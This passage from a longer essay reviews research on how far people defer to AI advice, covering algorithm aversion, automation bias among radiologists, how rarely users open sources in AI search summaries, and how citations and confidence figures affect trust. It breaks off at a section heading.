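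A chatbot's high accuracy doesn't determine who is accountable for a decision. If a doctor prescribes a drug on a chatbot's advice, the patient can still ask why it suits them, and the chatbot's record of accuracy doesn't explain why. Jäger argues that good authorities often try to give people understanding, as teachers do when they show pupils where their reasoning went wrong. A doctor who has only the chatbot's recommendation can't explain it to the patient.

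## When people defer and when they resist

The case for deferring to accurate advisers offers little reassurance if people defer just as readily to inaccurate ones. Experiments can test how selective people are, both about advisers and about answers. A patient is selective about advisers when she trusts a pharmacist over a neighbour, and about answers when she notices that something the pharmacist said can't be right. Zagzebski's argument for deference requires only selectivity about advisers, but effective control requires both kinds, because even a good adviser is sometimes wrong.

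### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known studies from before the chatbot era seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 students and saw the results of the model's forecasts, their own, or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

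People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Relying on themselves meant larger errors, since participants were wrong by about 27 percentiles on average and the model by about 22. The same reluctance appeared in three further studies, including two in which people's errors were nearly double the model's. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the first study's control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only its results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not measurably lower people's confidence in themselves.

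Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the true weight) and let them guess again. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it, compared with 30 per cent for those who believed it was the average guess of other people. Experiments with forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. Logg and colleagues also asked 199 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

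Feedback explains much of the difference, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. When Logg and colleagues reran one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks without showing anyone the model's record, 88 per cent of participants preferred the model's estimate to another person's, and 66 per cent preferred it to their own. Dietvorst's control groups had either leaned towards the model or split evenly.

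The gap between 88 and 66 per cent suggests that some apparent aversion to machines is attachment to one's own opinion. The task matters too. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, which may not be a mistake in matters of taste.

Expertise also affected how much weight people gave to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. One task was to forecast whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. With algorithmic advice, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did.

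People weren't very selective in either study. Logg's participants weighted identical advice differently because of its label. Dietvorst's participants responded to real evidence about the model, but they seem to have compared it with perfection instead of with their own worse record. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst's team found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is a little awkward for defenders of the final say, because the power to adjust advice can make people comfortable with it without helping them tell when it is wrong.

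### When nobody marks the answers

Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement usually gets no such feedback. Without it, people can become more confident in an AI that gives them incomplete advice, as Colombatto and colleagues found in the second of their event-planning studies. They randomly assigned 300 people to plan two events with or without AI advice, from which they had secretly removed three important steps. People who received the advice included 17.9 per cent of the removed steps in their plans, compared with 24.7 per cent for people working alone. Yet receiving the advice raised their confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

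People lost confidence in a fairly good model after seeing its mistakes, but gained confidence in incomplete advice whose faults they didn't see. The gain may be short-lived, since the same people's confidence in the AI was not measurably higher when they later planned another event without advice. Still, the gain suggests that people don't learn how accurate a chatbot is from using it unless something reveals its errors. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that participants rejected more wrong advice when they received money and immediate feedback.

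### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, 200 people could choose whether to ask for advice. They asked for it on 81 per cent of events, and 126 of them asked every time. The odds of asking were about five times higher for people who were one standard deviation more confident in the AI, and about four fifths lower for people who were one standard deviation more confident in their own planning. Among those who asked, people who were more confident in themselves also copied less of the advice.

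Asking for help when unsure is sensible if the feeling of being unsure is accurate. In the second study it was slightly accurate, since people who were one standard deviation more confident in themselves included about five percentage points more of the steps the AI had left out. Confidence in the AI had no measurable connection with whether people included those steps.

Self-confidence can also mislead people. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced stricter rules. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67) but not in the model's. They also tended to choose the model less often, even though it was still the better choice.

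### Prior trust and reasoning ability

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less and scored lower on a reasoning test were more likely to follow wrong advice. These are correlations, so trust may not be the cause.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, changed people's beliefs directly by randomly assigning them to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. In their second study, with 604 people, the machine video made viewers more selective, in that they were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. But people can spot a contradiction by reading the answer, whereas a confident, consistent and false statement that verapamil is safe with Paxlovid would show the same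 viewers no sign of error.

Reasoning ability may help people accept good advice as well as reject bad advice. In the weight-guessing experiment, Logg and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers moved further towards the algorithm's advice, which was nearly perfect (r = 0.21). They did not move further towards the same advice from people. Together with Shaw and Nave's result, this is weak evidence that better reasoners are more selective and not just more suspicious. The correlation is small, comes from about 100 people and concerns a different task.

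### Deadlines and stakes

In Shaw and Nave's study, a 30-second deadline had no measurable effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. We can infer little from this about a doctor with a full waiting room, who may have to choose between checking the advice and seeing the next patient.

Small payments made people somewhat more careful in experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues. High stakes, however, can give professionals reasons to defer. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues' (2025) study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, two radiologists said that they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that a doctor may be liable for disregarding a right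 recommendation as well as for following a wrong one.

A radiologist who orders a scan for legal protection is following an AI's advice without believing it. A follow rate would count this as deference, although the doctor's judgement is intact. Effective control requires both judgement and the freedom to act on it, and the doctor lacks that freedom.

### When the advice contradicts what people think

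People bring their own expectations to a chatbot. In *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, one of the researchers describes three experiments on how people reacted to AI suggestions that contradicted them. If events had gone as they expected, they tended to dismiss the suggestion and often assumed that the AI was malfunctioning. If something had surprised them, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own.

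Rejecting answers that contradict one's expectations is reasonable for someone whose expectations are usually right. The habit protects a patient who correctly believes that two drugs are dangerous together when a chatbot says they are safe, but it does equal harm to a patient who wrongly believes they are safe and dismisses a correct warning.

On contested public issues, people may resist an AI's arguments less than another person's. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four experiments with 2,061 people, who were more receptive to messages against their own opinions from an AI than from a person. They saw the AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them. But people can be more receptive to an AI than to a human opponent without being very receptive to either, and the evidence that they changed their attitudes was only preliminary. They may also be wrong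 to see the AI as less biased, since a company can train a chatbot to favour one side.

### Whether experts are protected

If knowledge of a subject lets people spot wrong answers, specialists should be the hardest to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 breast X-rays and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a BI-RADS category for each X-ray. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

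| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years in the job on average, read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but that group had only five people, too few to tell precisely how much.

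The radiologists had a suggestion for every X-ray, so the experiment has no figures for how they would have done alone. The gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced therefore combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start were also misleading. An AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, as this one was afterwards, would produce ten right answers in a row only about 3 per cent of the time:

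$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

A radiologist could fairly conclude from that run that the system was reliable. This supports the defenders of deference, because the radiologists may have been choosing a good adviser as best they could. It gives less support to the idea that experts can tell when a good adviser has made a mistake.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues ran a similar test with real AI software. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's markings and once without. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The three inexperienced readers confidently rated the falsely marked spots as clear 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers, a change small enough to be chance, and stayed at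 19 for the very experienced.

Specialists resisted false alarms about aneurysms much better than the specialists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong categories. Both groups were very small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the tasks also differ in a way that would explain it. A mark on a scan points to a particular spot, where an expert can look and see an ordinary loop in a blood vessel. A suggested category gives the expert less to check. Sánchez makes a similar point about flagged findings and written diagnoses, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory predicts this difference.

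The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 paper on collapsed lungs, also finds that junior doctors in earlier studies benefit most when the AI is right and suffer most when it is wrong. This is what we would expect if people defer to an adviser as a whole instead of judging each answer. Deferring in this way may still be the best policy for a beginner with a good system.

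Some doctors do reconsider the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed, and included that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how sure they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI.

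Experts can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Skitka found the same kind of omission error in students watching gauges. The breast-screening study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike Dratsch's, it shows directly that people did worse with the AI than without it.

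Training in AI did not fully protect doctors from bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. For one group, the model's advice was seriously wrong in half of the cases, while the other group's advice was unaltered. The doctors exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have given partial protection.

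Much of this deference may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### The experiment that would settle it

Together, these studies suggest that people are moderately selective about which advisers they follow but poor at choosing which answers to follow, except where an error is easy to see. But most of the studies used an AI that was wrong far more often than a good current chatbot, and few gave participants a fair chance to learn how accurate it was.

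A better experiment would randomly assign people to chatbots that are right, say, 60, 80, 95 or 99 per cent of the time, and reveal the correct answer often enough for them to learn the difference. It would then record how often each group followed right and wrong advice. The competing views make different predictions:

- If deference is indiscriminate, people will follow the 60 per cent chatbot about as often as the 99 per cent one.
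- If people are selective about advisers, they will follow the better chatbots more, and this will include following more of their rare wrong answers.
- If people are selective about answers, they will follow right advice much more often than wrong advice, however good the chatbot is.

Such an experiment would have to be large. At 99 per cent accuracy, a thousand people answering 30 questions each would see only about 300 wrong answers in total. It would also have to be long, because people need to check many answers to judge how accurate a highly accurate chatbot is. Someone who checks 20 answers has a 12 per cent chance of finding no mistakes if the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, a 54 per cent chance if it is right 97 per cent of the time and an 82 per cent chance if it is right 99 per cent of the time. Finding no mistakes in 20 answers is therefore some evidence against 90 per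 cent accuracy, but it barely helps to distinguish 97 per cent from 99 per cent.

The chatbot should also be better at some subjects than others, as real chatbots are. Participants might learn that it is excellent on tax and then ask it about medicines, where the experimenters have made it unreliable. Shaw worries that they would trust it on medicines too. If they instead became cautious about its advice on medicines after a few corrected mistakes, while continuing to rely on it for tax, they would be deferring much as Lange recommends.

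## Whether people check the sources, and whether the sources support the answer

Sources help users reject wrong answers only if users look at them and the sources are good enough to reveal the mistake. A patient who never opens the leaflet on verapamil can't use it to catch an error, and one who reads a carelessly written web page may become more confident in a wrong answer.

### Links in Google's AI summaries

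Much of the data on whether people check sources comes from Google searches. Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search pages. In one study, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to such pages, although 88 per cent of the summaries cited three or more sources.

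People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared, in 8 per cent of visits compared with 15 per cent without one. The kind of search might explain this gap, because questions and long queries are more likely to produce a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the gap remained after they allowed for the wording and length of the query and for differences between people. They still don't claim that the summaries caused the gap, since the summaries weren't randomly assigned.

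PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reported that Google dismissed the research as having a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The method does have weaknesses. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different summary in March, or none. It counted only the first three links in each summary, and on a phone Google may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". A better count might well exceed 1 per cent, but it would have to be many times higher to show that people routinely open the sources.

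A later experiment avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of search. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up so that nothing looked missing. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, and people whose extension hid it clicked on 0.61. The summaries cut these clicks by about 38 per cent. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the figure at 39.8 per cent.

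They also report that links inside the summaries received about 8 per cent of all clicks. The earlier figure of 1 per cent is a share of page visits, not clicks. In Pew Research Center's data, people who visited a page with a summary clicked on a link in it on 1 per cent of visits and on an ordinary result on 8 per cent, so roughly 11 per cent of those clicks went to the summary's sources. The two studies may count clicks slightly differently, but they don't seem to disagree by much.

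Google has argued that the visits its summaries do produce are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how quickly they left.

A low click rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Someone looking up a shop's opening hours has little reason to verify them, and neither study separates such searches from questions about medicines. Before AI summaries, people opened pages mainly to find an answer, not to check one. A summary makes opening a page optional, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory predicts that people will open one only when checking seems worth the effort.

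Supporters of links could also argue that sources protect people who never open them. If a million people see the same summary and 1 per cent follow a link, ten thousand readers can compare it with a source, and one of them may report a mistake. That would help later readers, but not a patient who has already taken the tablets. This protection also depends on many people seeing the same answer. When a chatbot replies to one person's description of their symptoms, nobody else is likely to read the reply.

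### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who could use a chatbot and the rest of the web at the same time. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, tested in 2001, but the wrong version gave Asian elephants, whose later test is more famous.

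A button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also visit any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, and 63 did so for none. Only 54 did so for some questions but not others.

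Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people opened an ordinary page, and neither did the question. People themselves differed enormously. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, the variance between people was 28.5, on a scale where the remaining variance is always π²/3, or about 3.3. The share of the unexplained variation that lies between people is therefore

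$$\frac{28.5}{28.5 + 3.3} \approx 0.90$$

Differences between people accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation that the measured factors did not explain. Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured factor. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about a fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary page. But participants rated their trust after the task, so what they found while checking may have affected their ratings. The researchers also gave about half of the participants a friendlier chatbot, which had no measurable effect on checking.

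Afterwards, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the answers. The largest group, 115 people, said they checked only in certain circumstances, often when an answer sounded wrong. Yet participants did not check wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. The questions were hard, so the wrong answers may have sounded as good as the right ones. This suggests that people can't be relied on to save their effort for the answers that need checking.

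The chatbot's own links made up only 1 per cent of the ordinary pages that participants opened, probably partly because the search button offered a quick alternative. But people who wanted to check an answer had both options, and they overwhelmingly chose to run their own search. This may even be the better way to check, because a new search can find pages that contradict both the chatbot and its source, while a cited page can show whether the chatbot reported it faithfully. People may therefore still have effective control, though the low use of links suggests that links contribute little to it.

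Access to the web did not free participants from depending on the chatbot. The odds of a correct final answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The table shows how these odds changed with each increase of one standard deviation in several other factors, after allowing for the rest:

| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
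| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| Confidence in one's own answer | no clear change | × 1.5 |
| Knowledge of AI and chatbots | no clear change | × 1.5 |
| Number of ordinary pages opened | no clear change | no clear change |
| Number of other AI pages opened | × 1.7 | no clear change |

The first three factors made people more or less likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether or not it was right. Sceptics rejected more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers. Even feeling familiar with a topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. People who knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right, although they checked no more often than others. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging what they found.

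It is more surprising that opening ordinary pages was not associated with greater accuracy. One reason may be that the researchers chose questions on which websites conflict. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. The researchers counted Colombia as right, but a Wikipedia list placed Venezuela above it. Participants may also have stopped as soon as they found a page that agreed with the chatbot. If people open more pages when they struggle with a question, a simple correlation will understate how much the pages help.

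People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing this to verify answers. Their own analysis only weakly supports the advice, because participants were no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did. The people who use several tools may simply be more accurate to begin with. Kelly and colleagues also found that different models tend to fail on the same questions.

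Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. They may well have checked more than they normally would, so the finding that 82 people checked every answer is weak evidence of how common such people are in general.

Even asking people to judge an answer may not make them look at its references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 university students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22 per cent and clicked on about 12 per cent. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, but they had more reason to check than most users do, because their task was to judge the answers.

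### Claims of evidence and evidence people can inspect

Browsing records show which pages people open but not what they write back to a chatbot. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly, and from ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers collect. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

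Biswas and Lin distinguish wording that suggests evidence from evidence that the user can inspect. If a chatbot writes, "According to the manufacturer's leaflet, these medicines are safe together," the mention of a leaflet makes the answer sound well founded, but the patient has nothing to open. A link would give the patient something to inspect, even if the page didn't support the answer.

Of the answers that someone could check, 31.9 per cent contained wording that invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33 per cent contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to one. The real gap is almost certainly smaller, because the software that detected such wording was right only 67 per cent of the time in a small manual check. Correcting for that would bring 31.9 per cent down to about 21 per cent.

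The released records also lose some of the links that users saw. Only 0.5 per cent of Perplexity's answers in the records contain an explicit link, yet Perplexity cited an average of about eight sources per answer when Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, put 712 questions to four AI search services through their ordinary websites. We therefore can't use the 1.33 per cent figure to estimate how often users had a source to open. A safer conclusion is that an answer can mention authority without giving a source. In the records, the two were almost uncorrelated (φ = 0.03, where 1 would mean that they always appeared together), though missing links would weaken any correlation.

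Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the answers and carried on without doing either after the rest. Biswas and Lin count a message as checking if it asks for evidence or confirmation, and as challenging if it contests the answer or offers a correction. An AI model labelled the messages, and a human reviewer who looked at a sample of each type agreed with 89 per cent of the checking labels and 92 per cent of the challenging labels.

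This suggests that people are less passive than the click data might imply, but the figure could be too high or too low. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and sent no further message, such as a patient who accepts the chatbot's assurance about verapamil and closes the window. The records also contain no clicks, so a patient who opened the leaflet, found that it agreed with the chatbot and went on to another question would count as having accepted the answer without checking it.

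Asking a chatbot for confirmation is also a weak check. The lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, which Biswas and Lin would count as checking. Challenging an answer usually shows more independence, since the user has to believe something is wrong, but users can also dispute correct answers.

Questioning was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 70 per cent or more of the answers. This resembles the split between people who always check and people who never do, but is much less extreme. Differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in questioning, so users also reacted differently to answers within the same conversation.

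Scepticism also seems to depend on the task. Of the conversations about technical help, 14.0 per cent were highly sceptical, compared with 5.2 per cent of those about writing. One plausible reason is that users can see the advice was wrong when a computer program still crashes, but have no such signal when a paragraph is weak.

### Trusting a link without opening it

If people rarely open links, a link may serve mostly as a sign of quality. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants rated AI-written answers from Google to questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and how often adults need vaccines. Only some answers had links, and the researchers randomly chose which links were valid and which were broken or invented.

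Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links did this as effectively as valid ones. Because the answers were the same in both cases, the experiment doesn't show that bad links lead people to accept more false answers. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. It was not significant for the questions on vaccines or healthcare.

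In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a web search based on the answer, while others got random citations from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations didn't raise trust more than one did.

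Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant citations did. When people inspected a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the lack of any increase suggests that a bad citation stops raising trust once someone looks at it.

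Participants inspected the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent. Inspecting a citation meant holding the mouse over its number to see a web address, which takes much less effort than reading the page. Even so, 42 per cent of the participants who saw citations inspected at least one during the session.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who inspected citations reported less trust in the answer, whereas in Li and Aral's, people with more trust clicked more but spent less time on the results. Some people may open a source out of doubt and others out of interest, and what they find can change their trust. Neither team randomly assigned people to open sources, so these correlations don't show whether trust or checking came first.

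Higher trust is also not the same as greater overreliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a person might rate an answer with links as more trustworthy and still be better at rejecting it when it is false. Li and Aral found slight evidence of this. Links made their participants click more and spend more time on the answers, as supporters of source transparency would hope. Warren and colleagues found that sources had only small effects on how people perceived an answer, so the increase in trust may depend on the setting.

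Links don't seem to discourage people from checking or challenging answers in real conversations either. In one of Biswas and Lin's analyses, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high after an answer with an explicit web address as after one without, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. This doesn't show that links make people sceptical, because a user who is already suspicious may ask for a link and then continue to argue.

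The worrying case is a wrong answer with a bad link. Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant links. Li and Aral used bad links but did not ask people to choose between right and wrong answers. An experiment with both bad links and that choice would show whether the extra trust leads people to follow more wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect that it would, since doctors were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when they thought a source supported it.

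### What the links lead to

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is much less likely to invent a source the way ChatGPT did for Schwartz. Two 2026 papers compare the pages a model cites with those its searches returned. In one of them, *What Drives AI Citations*, researchers repeatedly put 651 questions to gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, until early October 2026. The model cited 22,315 web addresses, all of which came from its own searches.

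GPT-4.1, an older model, did slightly worse. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 93.8 per cent of its citations in real conversations came from its search results. The other 6 per cent may still have been genuine, since a model can reproduce a real address from its training. But Yazan and colleagues noticed that the same model sometimes gave dead links, and they generated new answers until all the links worked.

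A page found through a search doesn't necessarily support the answer. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC audited how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers and serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect sources, in 31 per cent. A misleading source can reassure a user who only glances at its name, whereas a user can at least see when a source is missing.

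News is a demanding test because a page can go out of date within hours. Companies have replaced the models behind these services since 2025, so the figures shouldn't be taken as current error rates. An answer can be right and still have a bad source, so the 45 per cent figure isn't the share of answers that were false.

Ouyang and Narechania assessed 1,517 references that the nine systems gave in July 2025 and found large differences between systems. They scored the accuracy of each reference from 1 to 4, giving the lowest score to any that did not exist or would not open. The average was 3.25 for ChatGPT-4o, 3.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.19 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.27 for Qwen3. One researcher did the initial scoring, and the two then agreed on the results. The scores measure the quality of the references, not whether each one supports the sentence beside it.

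Even a real and relevant source may have been written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT (with web search on), Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different web pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16 per cent of these as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

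The true share of AI-written pages may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, and it classified about 31 per cent as human. If Pangram missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never mistook human writing for AI, about 23 per cent of the cited pages would be AI-written. This estimate is rough, partly because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

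AI-written pages can be accurate, but they are a weaker check on a chatbot than pages written by people. If a patient compares the chatbot's statement about verapamil with an article written by another language model, the two may agree because both models made the same mistake. The patient would reasonably, but wrongly, treat this as independent confirmation. The audit did not test whether the AI-written pages were accurate or supported the chatbot's answers.

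A website's name can give users some idea of whether a cited page is AI-written. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and government sites, received about 24 per cent of all citations but accounted for only 2.9 per cent of the AI-written pages. Most AI-written pages were on sites that the services cited much less often. A user who sees a familiar medical or government site beside an answer can therefore infer, without opening the link, that the page is less likely to be AI-written, but not whether it supports the answer.

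Many answers cited either no sources or too many to check. About 12 per cent of the answers to health questions had no citations, while ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer across all subjects. Reading that many at two minutes each would take almost half an hour. Even a conscientious user would probably read only one or two, and could easily miss a single source that contradicted the answer.

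A rough calculation shows how much depends on people looking in the first place. Suppose users open a source for a share *k* of wrong answers, the source exposes the mistake in a share *s* of those cases, and users then notice it and change their minds in a share *n*. The share of wrong answers they catch through sources is

$$k \times s \times n$$

If people open a source for one in ten wrong answers, seven in ten of those sources expose the mistake, and people act on half of the exposed mistakes, they catch 3.5 per cent of wrong answers. Perfect sources would raise that share to 5 per cent. Persuading people to open a source for half of the wrong answers would raise it to 17.5 per cent, even if the sources got no better. These figures are only illustrative, and the ten-point drop in agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that sources can help more when a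 researcher shows people a few good ones.

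## Whether saying how sure it is changes how far people follow a chatbot

Users can't check everything, and in Yazan and colleagues' study they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. A chatbot could help them choose which answers to check by saying how sure it is of each one. A patient who read "I'm only about half sure that these medicines are safe together" would have a specific reason to look at the leaflet. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help users choose, because it appears under every answer.

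### What a useful confidence figure looks like

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and says it is 90 per cent sure of each. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who believes the figure will expect 10 mistakes and get 30.

A chatbot that gets 70 of 100 answers right could be perfectly calibrated by claiming 70 per cent confidence in every answer, but the user could not tell from this which answers to check. A more helpful chatbot might claim 90 per cent confidence in 60 of the answers and get 54 of those right, then claim 40 per cent in the other 40 and get 16 right. It would be just as accurate and still well calibrated, but 24 of its 30 mistakes would be among the 40 doubtful answers. A user with time for 40 checks could find 24 mistakes by checking those, compared with about 12 by checking 40 at random. Researchers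 call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and it matters more for the user's effective control than calibration does.

### Why chatbots sound sure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame models' false answers on how developers train and test them. Early training teaches a model to produce plausible text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn, so it will get some of them wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model can only gain by guessing. A hesitant guess scores the same as an assured one, so the tests don't reward hedging either. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests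 deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

The companies' own rules set a higher standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer first and a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a similar document published in January 2026, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, encourage independent thinking, and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. The Model Spec likewise says models should help users weigh evidence and make their own decisions. Both companies therefore aim for something like effective control, although a model can fall short of its maker's rules.

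### Three ways to get a confidence signal

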